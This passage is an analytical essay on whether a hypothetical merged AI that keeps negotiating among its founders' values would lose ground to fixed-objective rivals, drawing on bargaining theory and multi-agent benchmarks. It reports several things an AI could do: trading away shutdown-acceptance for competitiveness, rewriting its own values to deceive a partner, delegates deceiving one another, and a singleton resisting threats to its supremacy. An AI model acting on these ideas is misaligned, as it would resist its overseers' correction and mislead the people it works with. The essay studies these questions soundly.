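# The competitive cost of internal negotiation in a pluralist merged AI

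## What is a pluralist merged AI, and why might it be slower than its rivals?

A pluralist merged AI is a hypothetical AI system that several parties form together and that keeps each party's values as a separate part. These parts continue to negotiate over the system's actions for as long as it runs. The parties could be existing AI systems, or the companies and governments behind them. The main alternative is to combine the parties' goals into one objective when they merge and pursue that objective from then on.

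The plural design appeals to parties who are unsure of their own values, or who do not want today's compromise to bind them forever. Its drawback is that negotiation takes time and computing power and can produce decisions that contradict each other. A fixed-objective rival, which pursues one unchanging goal and does not negotiate over ends, avoids both problems. The pluralist system's handicap is the speed, resources or consistency it loses relative to such a rival.

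### Trading and merging

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a passage in which the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a merger between two AIs. Humans build an AI to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet they could fight, but war uses up resources, may destroy the loser and may leave the winner vulnerable to a third party. Fighting is also pointless if both can predict who would win. So they agree that the paperclip AI would have had a 60% chance of winning, and both replace themselves with a jointly designed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor can make each lump of matter into whichever product it suits better, without any trade, and it deals with outsiders as a single agent.

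The economic argument is older. *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing list message by the computer engineer Wei Dai, considers two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, which are the losses caused when managers serve themselves instead of the owners.

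Dai thought AIs could avoid the agency costs too. Two AIs could build a third, have it optimize a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it), and hand over all their information and assets. Each founder would need to check the new AI only once, during construction. Dai expected that check to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single one. Dai thought minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals might stop consolidating when only two blocs remain, because they may need a trusted third party to verify the rewriting and none would be left.

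In the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that if AIs can coordinate far more easily than humans, then the ability to coordinate is part of what makes an AI competitive, and a safety method that removes this ability makes the AI less competitive. Dai's example was an AI that allows a human to shut it down or change it, which seemingly could not merge with an AI that does not allow this.

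A pluralist merged AI only partly fits the scheme. Its founders no longer fight, but it still bargains internally, and Dai counted bargaining among the costs of trade. It may also make a poor partner for the next merger, since nobody can verify an objective that is still being negotiated.

States also have reasons to consider such deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case where the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, the gamble is worth no more to either than a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000. In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a post that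 introduces the paper, a reader named OscarD suggested a joint superintelligence in which each country holds some influence within an internal "moral parliament", on the grounds that moral compromises are easier to strike inside one agent than between two. Another reader replied that this was essentially a values handshake, the term LessWrong uses for the 60–40 successor. The two proposals differ, though, in what happens after the merger.

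### Settling the goals once

In the simplest design the founders give the new system a fixed merged utility function. With two parties it has the form

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ record how much each party counts. All the bargaining concerns the weights, and it ends before the system starts. From then on the system takes whichever action it expects to yield the largest sum.

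The formula comes from the economist John Harsanyi, and it works well when the parties agree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that it fails when they do not. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would serve one party better without serving the other worse. To achieve this, the system must maximize a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated using that party's own beliefs. Dai's message had suggested averaging the parties' beliefs along with their goals, which is generally not Pareto optimal.

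Critch also found that the weights must change over time, so that parties gain or lose influence depending on how well they predict what the system observes. After each observation, each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party had given to it. Suppose the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4, and the system observes an event that the first party had given a probability of 30% and the second 90%. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.36, so the first party now has one third of the influence and the second has two thirds.

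Even so, the founders agree on the whole rule at the start, including how the weights will shift, and the system then applies it without renegotiation. This design differs from a plural one because bargaining ends at the merger, whether or not the weights change afterward. It assumes that each party has something like a utility function to contribute, but an AI built from neural networks may not contain one that anybody can isolate and add to another.

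### Keeping the negotiation open

The best-developed model of continuing negotiation comes from moral philosophy, where it was meant for a single person who does not know which moral theory is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched it in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, as a metaphor that he and his colleague Toby Ord did not think was exactly right. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A small group of delegates can still win on the issues that matter most under their theory by giving way on others.

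Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specified how the delegates negotiate and vote. Before a vote, delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options and agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote, and the winner is drawn at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, a rule they call proportional chances voting. Because even a small minority might win the draw, the majority has a reason to offer it something, whereas under ordinary plurality rule a bloc with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else.

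Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that counts all vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. The human-welfare delegates, the largest bloc in the parliament, want the pork pie, but all the others reject it. Half of the parliament finds the linguine with clams acceptable, but the delegates for all animals object strongly. The lentil curry is hardly anyone's first choice, but nobody strongly objects to it, and Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

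*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an AI that simulates a parliament of stakeholders, lets them deliberate, negotiate and vote, and follows the outcome. In a pluralist merged AI, the members of that parliament would be working parts of the system, each speaking and bargaining for one founder's values.

Internal bargaining is similar to the parliament, but it gives each moral view a share of the agent's money and time instead of a share of votes. When two views have unrelated priorities, each controls how its own share is spent. When they conflict, they trade, with one giving way on the current decision in exchange for a later concession.

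### One decision in each design

Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have merged, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new system must decide what to build on an asteroid. A paperclip plant is worth 10 to the paperclip side and nothing to the thumbtack side, and these values are reversed for a thumbtack plant. A mixed plant, which can use ore that either product alone would waste, is worth 6.2 to the paperclip side and 5 to the thumbtack side.

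With a fixed merged utility function, the system computes three sums. The paperclip plant scores 6, the thumbtack plant 4 and the mixed plant 5.72, so the system builds the paperclip plant. The thumbtack side gets nothing from this asteroid and can gain only from others where the ore favours thumbtacks.

A parliament of 60 paperclip delegates and 40 thumbtack delegates takes longer:

1. The delegates work out what happens if they make no deal. There is a 60% chance of a paperclip plant and a 40% chance of a thumbtack plant, which is worth 6 to the paperclip side and 4 to the thumbtack side.
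2. One of them proposes the mixed plant. At 6.2 and 5 it beats the gamble for both sides.
3. They find a way to make the deal binding. Without one, the paperclip delegates could vote for their own plant while the thumbtack delegates kept their word, and would raise their expected value from 6.2 to 8.48. The thumbtack delegates have a similar temptation.
4. They vote, all for the mixed plant, and the system builds it.

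The two designs differ in the answers they reach as well as in speed. Newberry and Ord argue that a weighted sum tends to pick extreme options and chooses a compromise only for a narrow range of weights. On this asteroid, it would choose a compromise only if the paperclip weight were between about 0.45 and 0.57.

In the parliament that Bostrom, and later Newberry and Ord, describe, the delegates believe a lottery will settle the vote, but the option with the most votes always wins. The delegates' belief gives them a reason to compromise, and the actual rule avoids the occasional absurd draw. This deception is harmless when the delegates are imaginary, but capable delegates inside a system that runs for years would probably notice it. The 60 paperclip delegates would then have no reason to deal with the other 40. The system would have to hold real lotteries and accept the results, or protect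 its minorities in some other way.

### Coherence

A system is coherent if no other set of choices would serve all its aims better than the choices it makes. A parliament can be incoherent even when every delegate is consistent. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, in which three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first theory's delegates rank the options A, B, C, the second's rank them B, C, A, and the third's rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament votes on one pair at a time, it can move from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. If each move uses resources, the parliament returns to A with fewer resources than it had at the start.

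Decision theorists call such a course a dominated strategy, because another option (here, staying put) is strictly better. A familiar argument holds that advanced AIs will avoid dominated strategies and must therefore behave as if they maximized a single utility function. If that is right, a pluralist system can become coherent only by ceasing, in effect, to be pluralist. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this argument. If the critique is sound, a system could avoid these losses without a single utility function.

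Newberry and Ord see bundling decisions as a partial remedy. The more decisions the delegates settle together, the more room they have to trade, and settling everything in one session would remove the inconsistency. But no one could work out the result of such a session, so they recommend convening the parliament only where the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly clear. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach. It includes a prompt that has a language model estimate how much computation it would take to follow simple moral rules or to simulate a bargain. The model is to choose the bargain when conditions are unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. A pluralist AI that worked this way would be slow only for some decisions, but these may well include the ones it makes when competing with a rival.

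### Rivals, centralization and the singleton

Any merged AI with a fixed utility function is a fixed-objective rival to its competitors. A pluralist system might therefore face other mergers, of the kind Dai described, as well as AIs that had a single goal from the start. It could respond by centralizing, which means moving decisions from many delegates to a few, to one, or to a single rule. Centralization could start small, with an emergency rule that lets one delegate act first and consult the others afterwards.

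Centralization concerns what goes on inside a system, not how many independent powers exist outside it. Bostrom (2005) supplied vocabulary for the second matter in *What is a Singleton?*, which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic"; its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals.

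One fictional example is the Culture, the society of superintelligent Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. In SayIt's *Conversation with plex* (2025), plex describes it as a kind of singleton. No one Mind oversees the rest, but they share enough of their values that they would unite to stop any Mind that began to do something repulsive.

So a pluralist merged AI could in principle be a singleton and stay plural, which raises two questions about its slowness. While it has rivals, does being slower force it to either centralize or lose? And does slowness still matter once no rivals are left to exploit it?

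No pluralist merged AI exists, and no two AIs have merged in Dai's sense, so the evidence has to come from theory, from present systems in which several AI agents work together, and from groups of humans and animals that decide collectively. None of these is a close match. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical language-model agents discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds and ended up more approving of violations of moral norms than the same model was on its own. Averaging identical judgments would have changed nothing, so the discussion caused the shift. But those agents were copies of one another and did not represent separate founders. Members of human parliaments and coalitions do have interests to defend, but they cannot inspect one another's reasoning or copy themselves, as the delegates in a merged AI perhaps could.

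## Where does the cost of continuing negotiation come from?

Negotiation can put a pluralist system at a disadvantage in four ways. The system may decide later than a rival would, use computing power on messages and calculation, take actions that work against each other, and be hard for outsiders to deal with. Faster hardware would reduce some of these problems but would do little about a delegate that holds out on purpose.

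### Delay

Bargaining does not have to be slow. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two players divide a pie by taking turns to make offers. Each rejected offer costs a round, and a pie worth 1 in this round is worth only d in the next, where d is between 0 and 1. Suppose that whoever makes the offer can expect a share x. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, and so can expect x of a pie that has shrunk to d. The proposer therefore needs to offer only dx, and keeps the rest. So x = 1 − dx, and the shares are

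1/(1 + d) for the proposer and d/(1 + d) for the responder.

With d at 0.9, the proposer gets about 53% and the responder 47%. The threat of delay determines the split, but the responder accepts the first offer as long as both players know everything about the game.

Going first matters less as the rounds get shorter, because d then approaches 1. When d is 0.99, the shares differ by half a percentage point. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) changed the rules so that both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of possible rounds grows and the cost approaches zero, the two players' shares swap, so the responder gets the larger one.

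Delegates in a merged AI have an ongoing relationship rather than a single surplus to divide. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds a second game that the parties play for as long as they disagree. Delay then becomes possible even when nobody has private information, although some versions of the game still lead to immediate agreement. In *Repeated bargaining*, a new surplus arrives every period, but any that arrives during a dispute is lost. The players then agree in every period, at least in the model's only stationary equilibrium. A pluralist system could imitate this by freezing new projects until the delegates settle the current dispute. That would discourage disputes, but any dispute that did occur would stop the whole system while its rival kept going.

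### Private information

Delay is harder to avoid when delegates don't know how much a deal is worth to one another. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) begins with the puzzle of why strikes and long lawsuits happen when both sides would gain by settling sooner on the same terms. The usual explanation is that each side knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to misstate it, so a costly dispute may be the only convincing way to show strength.

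Suppose one delegate controls an hour of computing time and another wants it. Each values the hour at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and knows only its own value. Ideally the hour would go to whichever delegate values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this if the parties act in their own interest, may refuse to take part and receive no outside subsidy. The result holds whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap, so that a worthwhile trade is possible but not certain.

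The owner gains by overstating the hour's value and the buyer by understating it, so some good trades fail. In the best procedure for this example, both name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. An owner who values the hour at v then asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the owner's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7, the owner asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they miss a trade that would have helped both.

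Under this procedure the hour changes hands only if the buyer values it by at least 1/4 more than the owner. That happens in 28% of cases, although it should happen in 50%. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that the parties still get 84% of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the less valuable ones. An outsider could recover the other 16% only by paying the parties 1/6 to take part, which equals the average value of the trades.

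Even this result depends on the parties walking away when it is clear from their offers that a trade would have been worthwhile, which happens in 7 cases out of 32. Real delegates would be tempted to try again, and if each expected a second chance, their first offers would change. In practice the bargaining would take longer.

In the model from *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992), a bargainer who expects a large gain is impatient and concedes early, so waiting before making an offer signals a strong position. This signaling does not recover the lost 16%. If both parties discount the future at the same rate, a delay that halves the value of a deal loses as much value on average as a 50% chance of no deal, so the same limit applies.

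AIs could exchange offers in microseconds, but that may not help much. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let bargainers choose how long to wait between offers, and found equilibria with delays that do not vanish as the shortest possible wait approaches zero. Waiting makes a bargainer's claim believable only if the bargainer loses something by it, and a microsecond's wait loses it almost nothing. When a rival is close behind, the delegates lose more with each hour of delay, so a shorter wait would probably be enough, but they would still have to lose something to be believed.

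The theorem has limits, and some of them favour a pluralist AI:

- If everyone knows that a trade is worthwhile, a fixed price between the two values works every time. The delegates may be uncertain about each other's patience without losing anything.
- Small sets of possible values can also remove the problem. If the owner's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a price of 2 catches every good trade when both values are equally likely.
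- The parties' values must be statistically independent, and the parties must be neutral about risk. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.
- In a market with m buyers and m sellers, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m².

A system with many delegates trading something standard, such as computing time, might therefore lose very little. Losses should be worst when two delegates bargain over something neither can get elsewhere.

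### Showing goals instead of stating them

If AIs could prove what they want, most of this bargaining would be unnecessary. Dai's merger already relied on the founders checking a new AI while they built it. Dai has also described how a single AI could prove what code it runs, a method he calls secure joint construction and credits to Tim Freeman. AI A agrees to be replaced by a new AI, and A and B watch the construction together so that B can see that the replacement runs the code A promised. A then hands over its resources and shuts down. If that code contains an explicit utility function, B knows what the new AI wants, and the two can bargain as in Rubinstein's model.

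Game theorists have studied what players can do once they can read each other's programs. Players in a one-off game need some insight into each other to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player gains by changing plan alone. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that this insight is often enough for them to reveal programs or commitments and do better. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, each could run a program that cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

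These methods are still fragile. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the early versions worked only if the two programs matched exactly, and language-model agents that could inspect programs in experiments engaged in deception as well as cooperation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that making agents reveal their source code or commitment strategies may be impractical.

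Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objects that secure joint construction helps only if the code contains a utility function that the other side can read. If the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side can watch it being built and still not understand it.

Ngo's other objection applies even when the goals are perfectly readable. Suppose A and B are dividing a cake, and A claims that it needs a larger share because it gets very angry without one. Even if this is a lie at first, A can use the construction process to turn itself into an AI that really does get angry, and B will then verify that the claim is true. Changing its own values is a drawback for A, but the extra cake may be worth it.

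B could use records of A's training to bargain over the goals A used to have rather than its present ones. A very capable AI might also work out another's real goals from what it knows of that AI's history. Ngo doubts this, because an equally capable AI can put as much intelligence into deceiving as the other puts into detecting. B could not determine A's real goals from old records either, because it might mistake a sincere change of values for a better disguise.

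The objection is stronger against a pluralist system than against a fixed merged utility function, which gives the founders only one opportunity to distort their goals because everything is settled at the merger. Delegates who keep bargaining have a new opportunity with every important decision, unless the system can stop them from modifying themselves between decisions.

### The number of approvals

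Delay also depends on how many delegates must agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine someone choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will vote on. This person faces external costs, which come from decisions that others make against the person's interests, and decision costs, which are the time and effort that agreement takes. Requiring more approvals raises decision costs but lowers external costs, which disappear under unanimity because anyone can veto a harmful decision. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

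Suppose a pluralist AI has 10 delegates and acts when any k of them approve. For illustration, let the external cost be (10 − k)² and the decision cost be k².

| Approvals required (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if decision costs triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 | 84 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 68 | 76 |
| 3 | 49 | 9 | 58 | 76 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 9 | 49 | 58 | 156 |
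| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The best rule requires 5 approvals. Suppose a rival appears and every hour of discussion costs three times as much. The lowest point moves to k = 2.5, and because k must be a whole number, rules of 2 and 3 tie for best. If decision costs rise to more than about 5.7 times their original level, the best rule is to let any one delegate act for the whole system.

That rule may be worse than a dictatorship. Buchanan and Tullock describe a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at public expense. Each resident pays only a fraction of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. The average taxpayer would do better with a single commissioner in charge of repairs. Ten delegates who could each spend the system's whole budget would have the same problem, and under enough time pressure they might prefer to put one of themselves in charge.

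The squares in the example probably understate the cost of requiring unanimity. If 9 out of 10 delegates must agree, the others can leave out one that asks too much. If all 10 must agree, each can withhold its consent to try to capture the entire gain from the deal. Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost of bargaining might then approach infinity in a large group.

Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, considers groups whose members differ sharply. Near-unanimity would take more bargaining than these groups can manage, but their members fear one another too much to accept anything less. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that such groups should make fewer decisions collectively. A pluralist merged AI is divided by design, so it would often be in this position.

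They also suggested replacing one large bargain with a series of small ones. Each small trade leaves less to fight over, so the parties have less reason to hide what they want. This is roughly the opposite of Newberry and Ord's advice to bundle decisions so that delegates have more to trade. The better choice probably depends on how much the delegates can hide. Bundling helps them find more good deals if they can verify one another's goals, but if they can't, it also raises the reward for bluffing.

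Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which is about AI agents that bargain for separate citizens, offers some ways to deal with hold-outs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner's agent could submit the lowest payment it would accept, and software would combine these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal. Homeowners could also be charged a regular fee in proportion to the price they set on their consent, if that price is high. Inside a merged AI, a delegate that demands a lot to lift its veto might similarly give up some of its future influence. Given Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, probably no such scheme would secure every worthwhile deal, but it could reduce what delegates gain by holding out.

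### Messages and calculation

Delegates with nothing to hide would still have to communicate. Among n delegates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need its own channel. Ten delegates could need 45 channels and 20 could need 190, so doubling the number of delegates roughly quadruples the number of channels. Ten delegates who all report to a coordinator need only 10 channels, but the coordinator then controls what each of them hears and may become the most powerful part of the system.

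The delegates also have more to calculate. If they bundle 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are 1,048,576 possible packages. A system with a fixed merged utility function has to search the same packages, and shortcuts help both kinds of system do this. But the fixed function gives each package a single score, whereas each delegate must score the packages separately, predict which ones the others would accept, and judge whether a refusal is a bluff.

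Krier expects AI to make most bargaining extremely cheap, so a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. That seems plausible for the paperwork. Cheaper bargaining would also make a pluralist AI far quicker than a human parliament, but it would compete with another AI that has the same cheap computing and less to negotiate. Krier concedes that "constant renegotiation is expensive even for AGI", and expects agents to settle on stable rules for most issues to save computation. A pluralist AI could do the same and reopen only the questions that matter most to its delegates. Developers can already measure some of the overhead of negotiation in systems built from several language-model agents.

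### Actions that do not fit together

A pluralist system can avoid much of this bargaining by letting each delegate make some decisions alone. But decisions that are sensible separately may add up to a bad result.

Suppose the merged paperclip and thumbtack AI has branches on two asteroids that are out of contact with each other. The paperclip delegate runs the first branch, where the ore suits thumbtacks. A paperclip plant there would be worth 4 to the paperclip side, and a thumbtack plant would be worth 9 to the thumbtack side. The thumbtack delegate runs the second branch, where the ore suits paperclips and the numbers are reversed.

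| | Value to paperclip side | Value to thumbtack side |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegate builds its own product | 4 | 4 |
| Each builds the other's product | 9 | 9 |
| Only the thumbtack delegate builds the other's product | 13 | 0 |
| Only the paperclip delegate builds the other's product | 0 | 13 |

Each delegate does better by building its own product, whatever the other does, so each side ends up with 4 when it could have had 9. A fixed merged utility function would prevent this. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first branch would compare 2.4 for a paperclip plant with 3.6 for a thumbtack plant, the second would compare 5.4 with 1.6, and each would build the plant that suits its ore. They would not need to exchange messages, because both would apply the same formula.

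Some people conclude from cases like this that rational AIs would always merge into a single maximizer. They argue that if a proposed merger would leave the parties short of the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes, some other merger would be better for both, and they should choose that one. The parties may disagree about which point on the frontier to aim for, but they both want to reach it. Since they can use lotteries over outcomes, the frontier never bends inward, and every point on it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. So the merged system should maximize a weighted sum, with Critch's shifting weights if the parties disagree about the facts.

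Ngo tests the argument on two agents, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent does not care who gets the cake, and a tiny incentive could persuade it to give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose goals the merged agent will serve, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

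Defenders of the single maximizer think the example is unfair. If Alice and Bob value every slice equally, they should be happy with a merged agent that gives each slice to whoever takes fewer resources to supply. Either might end up with nothing, but on average both would get more than from an even split. And if each slice is worth less to them than the one before, an agent maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities will usually divide the cake between them.

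Ngo's main reply is about who would hold power, and it compares a merger to a marriage in which each partner is responsible for some of the decisions. When the partners can't talk first, their choices may clash, leaving both worse off than if they had coordinated. One partner could fix this by making all the decisions and promising to give full weight to the other's wishes. But the other would have to trust that partner completely, since the partner in charge would no longer have any selfish reason to keep the promise. So both keep some power and accept the inefficiency, and Ngo thinks democracies do the same for the same reason.

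The reply is strong if the only way to get consistent decisions is to put one of the existing parties in charge. It is weaker if the founders can build a new system together, verify its goals and hand power to it, since neither founder would then rule the other. Ngo doubts that founders could do this with neural networks whose goals nobody can read. Until they can, it may be reasonable to accept some inconsistency so that the founders can keep a check on one another.

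### Dealing with outsiders

A system that is still negotiating its goals internally can be hard to make a deal with. Ngo imagines a small council deciding what happens with advanced AI. A dictatorship could easily join in exchange for a seat for its dictator. A democracy would find this harder, because many of its citizens might not want their current leader to gain that much power.

Some historical mergers also depended on simple goals. Royal marriages helped to unite Spain because the negotiators could treat each country's interests as if they were its royal family's. One company can buy another more easily than two countries can merge, partly because both companies have the fairly clear aim of making money for shareholders.

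Ngo thinks it matters more here that an agent's goals are legible, meaning that others can understand them, than that they form a single utility function. A neural network might maximize one utility function that no outsider can identify. A pluralist AI might do better if it published its decision rules and showed that it followed them. Outsiders would then know who has to approve a change, even if they didn't know what goals the system will have in ten years. Simpler goals would be even easier to explain, which gives the delegates a reason to simplify them.

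Even a transparent system has to choose an envoy to negotiate for it. Letting the envoy agree to anything is risky for the other delegates, but giving it narrow instructions may stall the talks. *Simultaneous Offers* (1990) models two-period bargaining through an agent with restricted flexibility, and finds that such agents can cause wasteful delays when the players are patient enough. An envoy that had to consult 10 delegates about every new proposal would be slower still. A fixed-objective rival could let its envoy accept any offer that scores well enough.

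### The rival's own copies

Fixed-objective rivals also spend effort on coordination. A large one would probably run as many copies as the merged AI has delegates, and 100 copies form the same 4,950 pairs as 100 delegates. Shared goals don't guarantee good coordination either. If two copies must protect two sites but cannot communicate, and each chooses a site at random, they leave one site unprotected half the time. A rule agreed in advance would solve this, but it may not cover whatever happens after they lose contact.

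Ngo and Dai disagree about whether AIs that share values would still have such problems. Ngo argues that even if two AIs have identical goals, each may be unsure that the other does, and would rather keep resources than hand them over. That can put them back in the position of the two delegates on their asteroids. Ngo's nearest human example is a population that hates its dictator but cannot organize to remove him. Dai answers that those citizens do not share values in the relevant sense, since each would prefer that somebody else take the risk. Dai argues that two AIs with the same utility function and the same starting beliefs would have no reason to lie to each other.

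Dai's conditions are strict, but a fixed-objective rival is much better placed to meet them. It can check whether a copy is genuine by comparing the copy's code with the original's, without anyone having to understand the copy's goals. The check becomes less useful once learning different things has changed the copies. Delegates with different values cannot use it at all, because they were never copies of the same original.

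## How large is the cost in AI systems that have been measured?

Developers often assign several language-model agents to the same task. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 compared teams of agents with single agents, and they give a rough idea of the disadvantage of spreading a decision over several minds.

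In nearly all the AI systems that have been measured, the agents shared a goal, so the results measure the coordination cost, which is what a system loses by spreading information and work over several agents. The disagreement cost is the further loss that occurs when the agents want different things. A pluralist merged AI would incur both. A fixed-objective rival would incur the coordination cost only when it chose to divide its work among copies, and it could give the whole task to one agent whenever that worked better.

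### Two agents with half a puzzle each

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone, such as finding a route through a maze or fitting meetings into several people's calendars. In one condition, a single agent saw the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. In the other, two copies of the same model each saw part of the puzzle, which was not enough to solve it, and exchanged messages until one of them submitted an answer. The experiment covered 11 models from seven companies, with 50 attempts at each puzzle.

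On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. They scored 44% lower on spatial puzzles, 24% lower on questions about relations (such as who is whose ancestor) and 15% lower on constraint puzzles such as scheduling. The drop may have been largest on spatial puzzles because one misread coordinate can make the rest of a route wrong.

In a further test, one agent received both parts, still separate, and had to combine them. On the spatial puzzles this agent scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for an agent that saw the whole puzzle and 0.43 for the pairs. Most of the loss therefore came from working through conversation, not from the difficulty of combining the information. The paired agents stated facts that appeared in neither part, failed to ask for what they lacked, never wrote out the combined picture, or accepted an answer without checking it. Four extra instructions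 aimed at these habits recovered about 38% of the loss. They also cut the average conversation from 18 turns to 16, although the messages grew longer.

Stronger models lost much less. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 together, while a single copy scored 0.99, a loss of about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 8%, and the weakest models lost roughly half. Both strong models came out in 2025, so newer ones may lose even less.

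Mixed pairs did worse than two copies of their stronger model. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, but one copy paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.73. If each founder's delegate ran on that founder's own model, the weakest model could slow down the whole merged system. The founders could avoid this by running every delegate on the best model any of them had.

### Up to a hundred agents

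*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing problems. Each agent held an equal share of the data and decided for itself what to send and to whom. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from every other agent. In problems of medium difficulty, such as keeping a running total, agents depend mainly on their neighbours. In the hardest problems, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

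The table shows how far groups' success rates fell below that of a single agent with all the data, as a share of the single agent's rate. The groups ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Agents | One agent can collect results | Agents depend on neighbours | Agents need data from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
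| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The lower rows make the cost of negotiation look larger than it is. The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent struggled too. At the 50-agent size, it solved only about 30% of the problems in the middle column, while the group solved 6%. A merger of a few companies or governments would probably have fewer than ten delegates, so the top two rows are more relevant.

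The groups also used far more computation as they grew. Groups of 100 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents wrote about 90 times as much text per round as groups of 2. Some agents answered before hearing from enough of the others, and some groups could not agree. In one run, 100 agents calculating a checksum produced 12 different answers, although 86 of them gave the same one. The agents had nothing to gain by holding out, so a group can fail to reach agreement without any conflict over values.

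Many groups settled on a leader without being told to. This worked well when the leader only had to collect partial results. On the hardest problems, groups did worse with a leader because the leader could not process everything the others sent. Centralizing a system therefore does not always make it more efficient, even when all its members want the same outcome.

### Coordinators and peers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a central coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results, while in others the agents debated as equals. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

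| Task | Central coordinator | Debate among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | −50% | −42% |

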